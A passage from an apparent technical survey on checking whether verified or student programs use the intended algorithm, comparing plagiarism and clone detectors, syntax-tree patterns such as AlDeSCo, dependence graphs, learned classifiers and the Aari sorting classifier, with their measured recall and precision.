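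This is an excellent result for a plagiarism detector, because a cutoff of 50% produces no false accusations. A fidelity audit that used the same cutoff and any one of these programs as its only reference would reject all the others. Comparing s⁺ with s⁻ could still work if programs for a rival algorithm scored even lower, but Prechelt and colleagues had no reason to test that.

Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, reports a similar pattern from teaching a course of about 100 students per term at Purdue University. Students often worked out a solution together at a whiteboard and then wrote their code separately. Dickey reviewed submissions to about 40 problems per semester over four years and found that even students who regularly worked together wrote very different code, except when the answers were short enough to look alike by chance. This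 is a teacher's observation, not a measured rate, but it is directly relevant here because the students shared an algorithm without sharing code.

### BigCloneEval and the four types of clone

Clone detectors are close relatives of plagiarism detectors. Software engineers use them to find duplicated code in large projects. Researchers usually sort clones into four types, which the lower-bound programs can illustrate:

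| Type | How the two pieces of code differ | Example, starting from the binary search with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only in spacing, layout and comments | Add a comment |
| 2 | Also in names, literal values and data types | Rename `low` and `high` to `left` and `right` |
| 3 | Also in some statements | Return 0 at once if the array is empty |
| 4 | In syntax, while performing the same computation | Rewrite the loop as recursive calls |

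Clone types describe how much the code differs, not whether the algorithm does. Changing `(low + high) / 2` to `low` in a binary search makes a Type-3 clone that uses a different algorithm, a linear scan. If "the same computation" means the same output for every input, the linear scan is a Type-4 clone of the binary search. A perfect Type-4 detector would then match all verified submissions to the lower-bound task with each other, whatever algorithm they use.

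BigCloneBench is the main source of data for testing clone detectors, and it draws on a collection of more than 365 million lines of Java. Its creators chose 43 functions, such as copying a file or sorting with bubble sort, and used a text search to find methods that might implement each one. Judges read each candidate and labeled it correct or incorrect. Pairs of correct methods for the same function form the clones. BigCloneEval packages the labeled files and measures recall automatically.

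*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) notes that the creators did not inspect each pair. A program classified the pairs by type and measured their textual similarity. Type 3 and Type 4 have no agreed boundary, so BigCloneEval divides the pairs beyond Type 2 into similarity bands: at least 90%, 70–90%, 50–70%, and below 50%.

The benchmark can only bound precision, because the text search missed many methods, and those have no label. Suppose a detector reports 100 methods as binary searches, of which the judges had labeled 60 correct and 5 incorrect. The other 35 are unlabeled. If all 35 are wrong, precision is 0.60, and if all are right, it is 0.95. Neumüller and colleagues count every unlabeled method as an error, so the precision they report is a lower bound.

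Measuring recall requires correct positive labels, since a detector that rightly rejects a pair mislabeled as a clone loses credit for it. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) argues that BigCloneBench is too permissive in labeling methods as sharing the same main function. It also points out that the dataset's creators did not intend it for testing how well tools detect clones that share only their meaning.

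Detectors do much worse when the code has no common origin. *SourcererCC* (2015) reports that the token-based detector of that name found every Type-1 clone in BigCloneBench. Among pairs that were 70–90% similar, it found 86% of those within one project but only 48% of those from different projects. The paper describes its poor recall below 70% as expected, since such pairs are outside the range of detectors that compare syntax.

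### Clone detectors against syntax-tree patterns

Neumüller and colleagues tested clone detectors as a way to recognize algorithms. A detector that receives a reference implementation can search for its clones, which should include other implementations of the same algorithm. The researchers compared four detectors with their own method on six functions from BigCloneEval. Their method uses hand-written patterns for the key features of an algorithm's syntax tree. Among the detectors, CloneWorks and SourcererCC compare tokens, NiCad combines token comparison with other techniques, and Oreo uses machine learning. The detectors' results came from an earlier evaluation that covered only code of at least 50 tokens.

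The detectors look for pairs, while a pattern looks for single methods. To make the results comparable, Neumüller and colleagues counted a pair as found by the patterns only if they matched both methods. Averaged over the six functions, recall was 0.62 for the patterns and 0.20 for the best detector. Multiplying the published rates by the number of pairs of each type gives approximate totals for each function:

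| Function | Pairs | Patterns | CloneWorks | NiCad | Oreo | SourcererCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 190 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Greatest common divisor | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 36 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Palindrome test | 13,530 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Bubble sort | 13,861 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
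| Binary search | 81,001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Oreo is the best of the four, but the palindrome test accounts for most of its average. About 80% of the palindrome pairs are Type-1 clones, which any clone detector should find. Without the palindrome function, Oreo's average falls to about 0.05 and the patterns' average to about 0.56, so the overall figure of 0.20 overstates how well the detectors perform.

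Only bubble sort and binary search name a particular method. The other four functions name a problem, and the labels don't say how a program must solve it. The greatest-common-divisor programs, for instance, could use either division or repeated subtraction. The results by type for bubble sort and binary search are therefore the most relevant to an audit:

| Type or similarity | Pairs | Patterns | CloneWorks | NiCad | Oreo | SourcererCC |
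|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bubble sort* | | | | | | |
| Type 1 | 39 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% or more | 21 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70–90% | 207 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| 50–70% | 1,646 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Below 50% | 11,944 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| *Binary search* | | | | | | |
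| Type 1 | 116 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Type 2 | 7 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 90% or more | 32 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 70–90% | 312 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 50–70% | 2,106 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Below 50% | 78,428 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

CloneWorks finds almost all the pairs that are more than 70% similar and almost none of the rest. Most pairs are below that level, and 86% of the bubble sort pairs and 97% of the binary search pairs are less than 50% similar. Programmers evidently tend to write even a very short algorithm differently from one another.

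The clone detectors beat the patterns on near-copies of binary search. The binary search pattern missed a common way of writing the algorithm, so it also missed every exact copy written that way. A clone detector only has to match the copies to each other. Detectors could therefore be useful for grouping near-identical submissions, so that a person reads one program from each group. The grouping would have to be strict, because changing one expression can change the algorithm.

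Counting pairs also lowers the pattern's score in the comparison. The pattern recognized 92 of the 403 labeled binary searches (23%), but requiring it to match both members of a pair reduces this to about 5%. An audit judges submissions one at a time, so 23% is the more relevant figure.

A clone detector's pair recall approximates how often it would match a submission to a single reference chosen at random. CloneWorks found about 470 binary search pairs, not counting those below 50% similarity, where its recall rounds to zero. On average, an implementation therefore matched only two or three of the 402 others. A library with many references would do better, because a submission has to match only one of them, but how much better depends on how the matches are spread. If most are among copies of the same few programs, adding references in those styles won't help match a binary search written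 in another style.

All of these figures measure how often faithful programs are accepted. The comparison doesn't give a false-accept rate for the clone detectors, so it can't show how often one would match a linear scan to a binary search or an insertion sort to a bubble sort. It also doesn't test the nearest-reference method, which needs a library of rival algorithms.

### Recent comparisons on independently written solutions

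*Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (Ebrahim and Joy, 2026) compares JPlag and Dolos with five metrics that researchers use to score code from language models. Dolos parses each program into a syntax tree and fingerprints the result, much as MOSS fingerprints text. One of the metrics, CrystalBLEU, measures how many short token sequences two programs share, excluding the sequences most common across all the programs.

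The tests used two sets of Java programs. ConPlag has 911 pairs of accepted solutions to 21 problems from the contest site Codeforces, of which 251 are plagiarized and 660 are not. IRPlag covers seven introductory exercises, with 365 plagiarized pairs and 95 pairs that involve independently written solutions. The tests measured how well each tool ranked plagiarized pairs above the others. One such measure is the probability that a tool scores a random plagiarized pair higher than a random independent pair, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

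Dolos ranked pairs best overall on the raw code. After Ebrahim and Joy removed comments, extra white space and import statements, CrystalBLEU did better than Dolos. CrystalBLEU, RUBY and CodeBLEU outperformed JPlag even on the raw code.

This ranking is a poor basis for choosing an audit tool. A detector ranks well here by giving low scores to independent solutions to the same problem, and many of those solutions presumably use the same algorithm. An audit needs pairs that use the same algorithm to score higher than pairs that don't. The datasets label who copied from whom but not which algorithm each program uses, so nobody can calculate an audit's error rates from these results. ConPlag's independent pairs may also be atypical, because its creators used existing detectors to filter the submissions before labeling them.

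Both datasets grade disguises on a six-level scale, from changes in comments and spacing (level 1) to changes in the program's internal logic (level 6). Every method performed best at level 1, and performance fell from level 4 onward. Level 4 covers splitting, merging and reorganizing functions, and level 5 covers replacing one control structure with an equivalent, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Legitimate variants of an algorithm routinely differ in both ways.

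At level 6, the goals of the two kinds of check conflict. Dickey describes this level of the scale as including substantive changes to the algorithm, but a plagiarism detector should still connect the altered program to its source. If someone copies a binary search and changes the midpoint to `low`, an instructor looking for copying wants the tool to report a match, but an auditor checking for binary search wants it to reject the program.

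Contest code also shows that shared material can distort a similarity score. A second version of ConPlag leaves out the standard templates that contestants paste into their solutions, which reduces the average program from 1,085 tokens to 589. Verified submissions also share specifications and supplied definitions, and a short algorithm may be only a small part of the file.

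## Tests of syntax-tree and control-flow matching

MOSS and JPlag compare flat sequences of tokens. A syntax tree also records how expressions and statements are nested, and a dependence graph records where each step gets its values. An auditor can use either to measure how far a submission is from a reference solution, or to search the submission for features that the intended algorithm must have. Searching has worked better so far, but someone has to write down the features of every algorithm.

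### Distance between syntax trees

The tree edit distance between two syntax trees is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. An edit inserts a node, changes a node's label, or deletes a node, in which case its children move up to its parent. Some tools give these edits different costs, but here each counts as 1. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes for research on language models, converts the distance Δ into a similarity, where |T| is the number of nodes in tree T:

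similarity = 1 − Δ(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

The syntax tree of the binary search with a loop has 34 nodes, counting the root and one node for each statement, operator, variable and number. The expression `(low + high) / 2` has five of them (`/`, `+`, `low`, `high` and `2`). Deleting all but `low` gives `mid := low`, which turns the program into a linear scan. This takes at least four edits, because the trees differ in size by four nodes and each edit adds or removes at most one. The similarity is 1 − 4/34, or 0.88.

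Now compare the same program with a recursive binary search:

```
search(low, high):
    if low = high:       return low
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < target:  return search(mid + 1, high)
    else:                return search(low, mid)
```

This tree has 30 nodes, and at most 24 of them can pair with a node of the same label in the loop version's tree, so at least 10 of the loop version's 34 nodes need an edit. The plain linear scan has 21 nodes and the program with `mid := low` has 30, so turning one into the other takes at least 9 node edits.

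| Programs compared | Same algorithm? | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search with a loop, and the same program with `mid := low` | No | 4 | 0.88 |
| Binary search with a loop, and recursive binary search | Yes | at least 10 | at most 0.71 |
| Program with `mid := low`, and plain linear scan | Yes | at least 9 | at most 0.70 |

An audit that labeled each program by its nearest reference would classify the program with `mid := low` as a binary search. This is because edit distance weights all nodes equally, even though a few of them determine how much of the array each pass rules out.

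*Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) assumes that solutions a few edits apart probably use similar approaches. It counts node insertions, deletions and moves, and gives examples of student solutions that are 56 and 530 edits apart. The assumption is reasonable for choosing a varied set of solutions to show a class, where an occasional mistake does little harm. It is much riskier for an audit, because a substitution can be a very small edit.

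Midolo and Tramontana (2023), in *A Robust and Automatic Approach for Matching Algorithms*, use edit distance to recognize algorithms. They parse a Java method, reduce it to an ordered list of statement types, such as *for*, *if* and *assignment*, and find the stored template with the nearest list. In their main example, a bubble sort differs from the bubble sort template by one extra variable declaration. They report a similarity of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, leaving out the markers that close each block. Counting those markers, the longer list has 10 entries instead of 7, and the similarity is 0.90.

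They tested four methods and identified all of them. Two were non-recursive quicksorts, one keeping its pending work in a stack object and the other in an array. Each scored about 0.85 against the template written in its own style, but only 0.42 and 0.46 against the other quicksort template. The array version scored 0.30 against merge sort. A quicksort in a style that no template covers could therefore score not much higher than a different algorithm.

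Midolo and Tramontana acknowledge that algorithms that behave differently can have similar statements. Exchange sort, which compares each position with every later one and swaps when they are out of order, can have the same list as their bubble sort: two loops, a condition and a three-line swap. The binary search and the version with `mid := low` also have the same list, just as they have the same JPlag tokens.

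### How AlDeSCo describes an algorithm

AlDeSCo is the pattern-matching prototype that Neumüller and colleagues compared with clone detectors. They first presented it at a 2024 conference on code quality. A user describes an algorithm's key features in a small language embedded in Java, and the tool searches the syntax trees of a code base for methods that have them. The language has these main parts:

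| Part | What it does | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Matches one kind of construct, with any details the user leaves open | A loop whose condition uses `<` or `<=` |
| Wide wildcard | Skips any number of neighboring statements | Ignore logging before a loop |
| Depth wildcard | Finds something at any level of nesting | A variable somewhere in an expression |
| Binding | Requires two parts of the pattern to refer to the same thing | The variable tested is the one changed |
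| Alternatives | Accepts any one of several forms | A *for* loop or a *while* loop |
| Optional part | Accepts code with or without a feature | A final `return` |
| Unordered matching | Accepts parts in any order | Two independent assignments |

A pattern can describe recursion by binding a method's signature and then requiring a call with that signature inside the method. Bindings can also link patterns for separate methods, so that a quicksort pattern can require the partition method to call a particular swap method.

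The researchers' main example is a pattern for prime factorization. In plain words, it is:

```
a method containing
    a loop whose condition uses < or <=, and whose body starts with
        a loop whose condition applies % or / to NUM and INDEX, containing
            an assignment to NUM that reads INDEX
    and optionally, after that, a return
```

NUM and INDEX are bindings, and `%` is Java's remainder operator. The pattern matches this program:

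```
prime_factors(n):
    primes := empty list
    for i := 2; i <= n; i := i + 1:
        while n % i == 0:
            add i to primes
            n := n / i
    return primes
```

The matcher starts at the method and reaches a wide wildcard, which could skip zero, one, two or three of the statements in the body. It tracks all four possibilities. The match can continue only if the wildcard skips one statement, the creation of the list, because the next statement is then a loop. The loop's condition uses `<=`, as the pattern requires, and the pattern accepts any operands.

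The loop contains another loop, whose condition applies `%` to `n` and `i`. The matcher binds NUM to `n` and INDEX to `i`. A second wildcard can skip nothing, the line that adds to the list, or both lines. If it skips one line, the matcher reaches `n := n / i`, which writes the variable bound to NUM and reads the one bound to INDEX. If the line were `m := n / i`, the match would fail. The rest of the pattern can match in three ways, depending on what consumes the `return`, and the tool merges the three matches into a single result.

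The pattern doesn't require `i` to start at 2 or to increase, and it would accept `n := n - i` in place of the division. This looseness matters less in an audit than in a search of arbitrary code. In an audit, the verifier has already ruled out programs that compute the wrong thing, so the pattern mainly has to exclude correct programs that use a different algorithm.

### A pattern for the sorted array

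A pattern for the binary search with a loop could require the following:

```
a loop whose condition compares LOW and HIGH, containing
    an assignment to MID that reads both LOW and HIGH
    a condition that reads an array at position MID
    in any order, within the branches of that condition:
        an assignment to LOW that reads MID
        an assignment to HIGH that reads MID
```

This accepts the original program and rejects the plain linear scan, which has no midpoint. It also rejects the version with `mid := low`, because that assignment doesn't read HIGH.

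The pattern has errors of both kinds, however. The assignment `mid := low + (high - low) / (n + 1)`, rounded down, reads both variables but always gives `low`, since `high - low` is never more than n. A program with this assignment is a linear scan, but the pattern accepts it. Requiring a division by 2 would exclude this program, but the pattern would then need alternatives for other ways of halving a number, such as a bit shift.

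The pattern rejects the recursive binary search because that version passes new bounds as arguments instead of assigning them, so the pattern needs a separate alternative for it. The pattern also rejects another legitimate variant, which stores the start and length of the remaining range, because it has no variable for the upper end. Each gap is easy to fix once someone notices it.

### Results on six algorithms

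Neumüller and colleagues wrote their patterns from up to three web implementations of each algorithm. They didn't look at BigCloneEval's methods until after the evaluation, so the results measure how well the patterns work on code the researchers had not seen.

| Algorithm | Methods searched | Found | Missed | Wrong matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | 1,302 | 18 | 3 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
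| Greatest common divisor | 2,024 | 14 | 9 | 26 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Fibonacci numbers | 3,608 | 212 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Palindrome test | 3,735 | 158 | 10 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Bubble sort | 23,454 | 162 | 5 | 42 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Binary search | 57,890 | 92 | 311 | 44 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The average F1 is 0.74, and the precision figures are lower bounds.

The bubble sort result is the most encouraging for an audit, because the pattern matched even implementations that look very different from one another. The perfect score for Fibonacci numbers means less, because the benchmark contains only very similar recursive versions. The researchers did not write the pattern to cover loops, so it would reject an ordinary program that uses a loop to add up the numbers.

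For binary search, an audit with this pattern would falsely flag about three quarters of the faithful submissions. Neumüller and colleagues believe they missed a common variant because they built the pattern from just two reference implementations. That is plausible, given how easily the sketch above misses variants. Their test didn't allow them to revise the pattern, but an auditor can read the rejected submissions, add the missing variants and run the pattern again. The auditor would then need fresh submissions to measure the error rates, because the revised pattern will do well on the programs used to revise it.

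The precision figures are a poor guide to how many substitutions an audit would miss. The pattern matched 42 of the roughly 23,300 methods without a bubble sort label, or 0.2%, but most code has nothing to do with sorting and is easy to reject. In an audit of verified sorting programs, every submission sorts, so the number of missed substitutions depends on how often the bubble sort pattern accepts an insertion sort or an exchange sort, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

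The search for binary search took more than ten minutes, while the other five searches each took less than one. It was slow because the matcher tried every combination of bindings, and a few methods were hundreds of lines long and contained a great many variables. Verified solutions to textbook tasks are usually much shorter, but long proof annotations could cause the same slowdown if the auditor left them in.

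### What control-flow and dependence graphs keep

A control-flow graph represents the possible orders of execution, but not whether the code uses, say, a *for* loop or an equivalent *while* loop. Two different algorithms can have graphs of the same shape, as the version with `mid := low` showed.

A program dependence graph has a node for each statement or condition and two kinds of edge. A control edge leads from a condition to a statement if the condition determines whether the statement runs. A data edge leads from one statement to another if the first may set a variable that the second may use before the variable is set again. The graph therefore leaves out the order of statements that don't depend on each other. *Rethinking Dependence Clones* describes this as an advantage over methods that compare syntax.

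In the binary search's dependence graph, the assignment to `mid` has data edges from all four assignments to the bounds: `low := 0`, `low := mid + 1`, `high := n` and `high := mid`. Changing this assignment to `mid := low` removes the two edges from the assignments to `high`. These missing edges reflect the change of algorithm better than a count of deleted nodes does.

But a matcher has to take those edges into account, and the best-known detector of this type would probably ignore them. *GPLAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) looks for one procedure's dependence graph inside another's. It labels each node only with its type, such as *assignment* or *return*, and by default accepts a match that covers 90% of the original graph. The binary search has 14 nodes, including declarations. Without the assignment to `mid`, the remaining 13 nodes (93%) match the altered program exactly.

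That tolerance is useful for catching copies. Liu and colleagues spent two hours disguising a 667-line program by reordering statements, swapping loop types and inserting code until neither MOSS nor JPlag recognized it. GPLAG matched all six procedures that were large enough to test, in less than a tenth of a second. Liu and colleagues also argue that false accusations are unlikely because two developers given the same task will probably produce different dependence graphs. In a fidelity audit, a faithful submission will therefore often fail to match the reference.

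Jamil (2017), in *Smart Assessment of and Tutoring for Computational Thinking MOOC Assignments using MindReader*, makes the same objection for grading, that the instructor would have to list every acceptable solution. Even exchanging two variables can produce different graphs, depending on whether the student does it in place or in a separate function. Jamil proposes matching larger concepts instead, so that a "counter loop" can be either a *for* loop or a *while* loop. In one example, the reference bubble sort repeats until a pass makes no swaps, and a student's version with a fixed number of passes doesn't match it until a curator adds a rule that accepts both. This design reduces the number of complete solutions to list, but people still have to supply the equivalences. Jamil gives no measured error rates.

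Exact matching can also be slow. Deciding whether one graph contains another is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) notes that computing the edit distance between two graphs is NP-hard, and *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) uses a greedy approximation instead.

Liu and colleagues measured running time by comparing a text viewer of nearly 16,000 lines with a copy of itself. Testing all 11,449 pairs of procedures took about 20 minutes, even with a limit of 100 seconds per pair. The time fell to 7 seconds when they skipped pairs whose counts of node types differed too much, but this lost 11 of the 125 matches. Running time would seldom be a problem in an audit of short textbook programs, where the variety of faithful solutions is harder to deal with.

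### Normal forms and templates with gaps

Compiler researchers tried to reduce that variety before comparing programs. In *Automatic algorithm recognition and replacement*, Metzger and Wen (2000) wanted to find poor algorithms in existing programs and replace them with ones that run in parallel. According to Neumüller and colleagues, the method extracts loops, rewrites them into a standard form without changing what they compute, and compares them with a database of patterns in the same form. For example, it could replace a recognized matrix multiplication with a call to a fast library. Metzger and Wen analyzed the running time in theory but didn't report how accurately the method recognized algorithms in real code.

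Alias and Barthou (2003), in *Algorithm Recognition based on Demand-Driven Dataflow Analysis*, judged that syntax-tree and control-flow matching needed little computation and was easy to extend, but it couldn't recognize the same computation with a different data structure and only partly handled changes to loops. Their method converts a program into equations that relate each value to the earlier values it comes from, which removes many differences in how loops and storage are arranged. It then compares these equations with a template that can contain unknown operations.

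Alias and Barthou's small example has a template that updates a value in a loop by applying an unknown operation X and doubling the result. The program to be recognized tracks the largest number so far and records, as a string of bits, where each new maximum occurs. The matcher solves for the X that would make the two agree. Even this single loop produced a search with 72 states. They had not yet tried the method on benchmark applications.

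They proposed a use very close to a fidelity audit. If a specification calls for Gaussian elimination and the analyzer can't find it, they wrote, one may suspect an error. The matching problem is undecidable, so their method has to miss some matches. It also doesn't use algebraic facts such as a + b = b + a.

A more practical restriction is that a template's loop bounds and array positions must be linear functions of its loop counters and fixed parameters. Binary search doesn't fit, because the position it reads depends on earlier comparisons, and neither does following parent pointers in union-find. The approach therefore suits matrix code much better than search or graph algorithms.

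Later compiler work uses this kind of matching for short, regular fragments. *Source Matching and Rewriting* (2022) first finds fragments whose control dependences are identical to those of a known idiom, then checks the data dependences and replaces each match with a library call. Checking the control structure first keeps the search manageable in programs with millions of lines. Exact matching suits compilers because a wrong replacement breaks the program and a missed one only leaves it slower, but in an audit each missed match produces a false flag.

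### Classifiers that learn from graphs

A classifier trained on labeled programs does not need written patterns. *Multi-View Graph Representation for Programming Language Processing* (Long, Xie and colleagues, 2022) represents each program as four graphs. One shows how data moves between variables, another the order of operations, and a third which operations read and write which variables. The fourth combines the other three. A neural network gives each node a list of numbers based on the node's type and repeatedly updates that list using the node's neighbors. It then condenses each graph into a single list and uses all four lists to estimate the probability that each algorithm is present.

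On POJ-104, a standard set of 52,000 C programs, the method reached 94.96% accuracy, and the four earlier methods scored between 90% and 95%. The labels identify which of 104 contest problems a program solves. A bubble sort and a merge sort submitted to the same problem would have the same label, so these scores are not strong evidence of algorithm recognition. Long and colleagues also suspect that a program's input and output formats reveal which problem it solves.

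They therefore built ALG-109, a set of 11,913 C and C++ programs. Former programming contestants labeled the algorithms and data structures in each program, about two on average. The results were much lower:

| | All 109 labels | 10 most common labels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 over all labels | 65.3% | 80.2% |
| Programs with every label correct | 36.3% | 58.4% |
| Individual label decisions that were wrong | 1.0% | 6.7% |

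The 1.0% in the last row is less impressive than it looks. A classifier that never assigned any label would get only about 1.8% of the decisions wrong, because each program has about two of the 109 labels.

The most common label is *recursion*, with 4,365 programs, followed by *depth-first search*. Labels such as *recursion* and *greedy algorithm* name broad techniques and are too vague for most audits. Long and colleagues report that their method is better than two earlier ones at distinguishing Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, from Prim's, which finds a lowest-weight network. A verifier already distinguishes these two because they return different answers. An audit more often has to separate two algorithms for the same problem, such as Dijkstra's and the slower Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths.

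Removing each graph in turn suggests which ones the classifier uses. Removing data flow lowered F1 from 65.3% to 62.3%, the largest drop. Removing control flow lowered it to 64.2%, and adding a syntax tree made almost no difference. The reported variation is about one point, so the evidence is reasonably good for data flow but weak for control flow.

In *GraphPass*, Saglain (2026) trained networks to choose compiler settings for 5,000 artificial control-flow graphs. The right choice depended only on which of five program families a graph came from, so the task amounted to recognizing the family. One network scored 92.2% with the correct edges and 95.0% with all the edges removed, so it could evidently do well from the contents of the blocks alone. High accuracy from a classifier that receives a control-flow graph therefore doesn't show that control flow helped.

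The information recorded for each block also matters. *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026) compares graph networks with representations from language models on tasks that include algorithm classification. For the graph networks, it can describe each block by how many instructions of each type it contains. Changing the midpoint in a binary search to `(low + low) / 2` turns the search into a linear scan, but unless a compiler simplifies the expression, the instruction counts and the control-flow graph stay the same. A classifier that uses only those features therefore can't distinguish the two programs.

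Learned classifiers also require manual work. Neumüller and colleagues point out that adding an algorithm requires new labeled examples and retraining, whereas a pattern can start from two or three implementations. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) combines the approaches by pairing code analysis with a language model.

### Patterns for graph and tree algorithms

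All six algorithms in the AlDeSCo evaluation fit in a single method, and none uses a graph or tree as its data structure. Benchmarks of verified programs include harder tasks, often with several functions that share a data structure. Neumüller and colleagues designed their language to link patterns across methods but left testing this to future work. ALG-109 contains 775 programs labeled with segment trees and 548 with union-find, but Long and colleagues don't report how often their classifier confuses either one with an alternative that meets the same specification.

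Union-find with path compression and union by rank shows how much work it takes to write these patterns. A pattern for path compression could look for `parent[x] := find(parent[x])` inside a recursive `find`. It would also need to cover the version with two loops, one that follows the pointers to the root and another that redirects them. Some programs use `parent[x] := parent[parent[x]]`, which moves each element's pointer up by one step and gives the same bound on total time. Whether to include that version depends on the auditor's criterion. A separate pattern for `union` would have to check that the comparison of ranks determines which root becomes the parent, because a program can maintain the ranks correctly without ever using them to choose.

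None of this is especially difficult, and an auditor who scores hundreds of submissions to the same task could justify the effort. A benchmark with a few submissions to each of many tasks would get much less use out of each pattern. AlDeSCo also reads only Java, so Dafny and Verus programs would need a new parser, and patterns for Lean would have to describe recursive functions more often than loops. Neumüller and colleagues have begun generating patterns automatically from reference implementations. In early experiments, they got good precision and recall when they used the right rules for which details to ignore, but they don't yet have a reliable way to choose those rules.

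## Studies that recognise the algorithm in student programs

Teachers dealt with algorithm substitution long before anyone benchmarked verified code. A student told to write insertion sort can call the library's sorting function and pass every test, because the tests compare only outputs. A teacher who reads the code will notice, but reading takes time. *Static Program Analysis for Recognizing Sorting Algorithms* (Taherkhani, 2008) gives the example of a course with hundreds of students at Helsinki University of Technology.

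### Sorting programs and decision trees

That thesis led to Aari, a tool that classifies Java sorting programs. It reads only programs that have passed their tests, much as a fidelity audit reads only programs that have passed the verifier. Over several versions, it came to use four kinds of feature:

| Feature | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical measure | A count | Lines of code, loops, variables |
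| Role of a variable | What the variable is for | A "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far, such as the smallest element in a selection sort |
| Beacon | A detail that suggests a particular algorithm | The inner loop's counter starts at the outer loop's counter |
| Schema | The outline of an algorithm, without the details | A loop inside a loop, with a swap in the inner one |

Aari feeds these features into a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a label. According to Taherkhani (2012), a tree built by hand was 86% accurate. The researchers then used C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from labeled examples which questions best separate the classes. From 209 textbook and website programs, it learned a tree with just four questions:

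```
Is it recursive?
  yes:  Is it tail recursive?            yes -> quicksort

no  -> merge sort
  no:   Is there a most-wanted holder?   yes -> selection sort

no  -> next question
        Does the inner counter start     yes -> insertion sort
        at the outer counter?            no  -> bubble sort
```

A tail-recursive function calls itself as its last action. Quicksort typically does this, while merge sort still has to merge after its recursive calls return. The researchers held out each of the 209 programs in turn, trained on the rest, and achieved 98.1% accuracy.

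Taherkhani, Korhonen and Malmi (2012), in *Classifying and Recognizing Students' Sorting Algorithm Implementations*, then tried this tree on new programs from first-year students. The students wrote any sort they liked in the first week, and one of the algorithms from the course material after the lectures. The researchers labeled the 192 programs that passed the tests by hand and compared the labels with Aari's:

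| Label given by hand | Programs | Aari correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 29 | 28 |
| Insertion sort | 17 | 16 |
| Selection sort | 36 | 36 |
| Merge sort | 20 | 12 |
| Quicksort | 34 | 34 |
| Inefficient variants of insertion and selection sort | 23 | 13 |
| Other | 33 | 5 |
| Total | 192 | 144 |

Aari correctly classified 93% of the programs that belonged to its five classes, but only 75% of all programs. The programs outside those classes included heapsorts, methods the students had made up and four calls to Java's own sorting function. Aari's decision tree has no label for "none of these", so it gives every program one of the five labels. A library call has no recursion, no most-wanted holder (a variable that stores the best value found so far) and no inner loop, so the tree labels it bubble sort.

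The error rates of an audit based on this tree would depend heavily on the intended algorithm. If the task were bubble sort, the audit would accept 28 of the 29 real bubble sorts, a true-accept rate of 0.97, but it would also accept 19 of the 163 other programs, including the library calls. If the task were merge sort, the audit would accept none of the 172 other programs but would falsely flag 8 of the 20 real merge sorts. Aari did not detect the recursion in four of these and wrongly classified the other four as tail recursive.

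Thirteen of the inefficient variants were selection sorts that swap elements inside the inner loop instead of storing the position of the smallest one. Aari classified ten of them as insertion sorts. Taherkhani and colleagues count that as a mistake, but they accept that one could reasonably say these programs are not selection sorts. An audit's written criterion would need to state whether such programs count as selection sorts.

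The submissions also show what students write when the task leaves the algorithm open. In the first round, only 6 of 112 wrote a merge sort or quicksort. In the second, 48 of 80 did, but two students still called the library. Another submitted Bozo sort, which swaps random pairs until the list is in order.

### Why the later accuracy figure is higher

Taherkhani and Malmi (2013), in *Beacon- and Schema-Based Method for Recognizing Algorithms from Students' Source Code*, added schemas and more beacons, and divided the five algorithms into nine classes. For example, insertion sort with swaps and quicksort with a well-chosen pivot each became a separate class. The new method first looks for a schema, so that it can analyze the sorting code without the surrounding program. When tested on 368 programs, again holding out one at a time, it classified 357 correctly (97.0%). In seven of the 11 mistakes,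 it confused bubble sorts and the variants that swap in the inner loop with one another.

The change from 75% to 97% is not a like-for-like improvement in accuracy on student code. The 368 programs are the original 209 plus 159 from students, and the 159 match the earlier 192 class by class, minus the 33 labeled "other". The later evaluation therefore left out the programs that had caused most of the trouble. Each of its trees was also trained on other submissions from the same course, while the earlier tree was trained without any student code.

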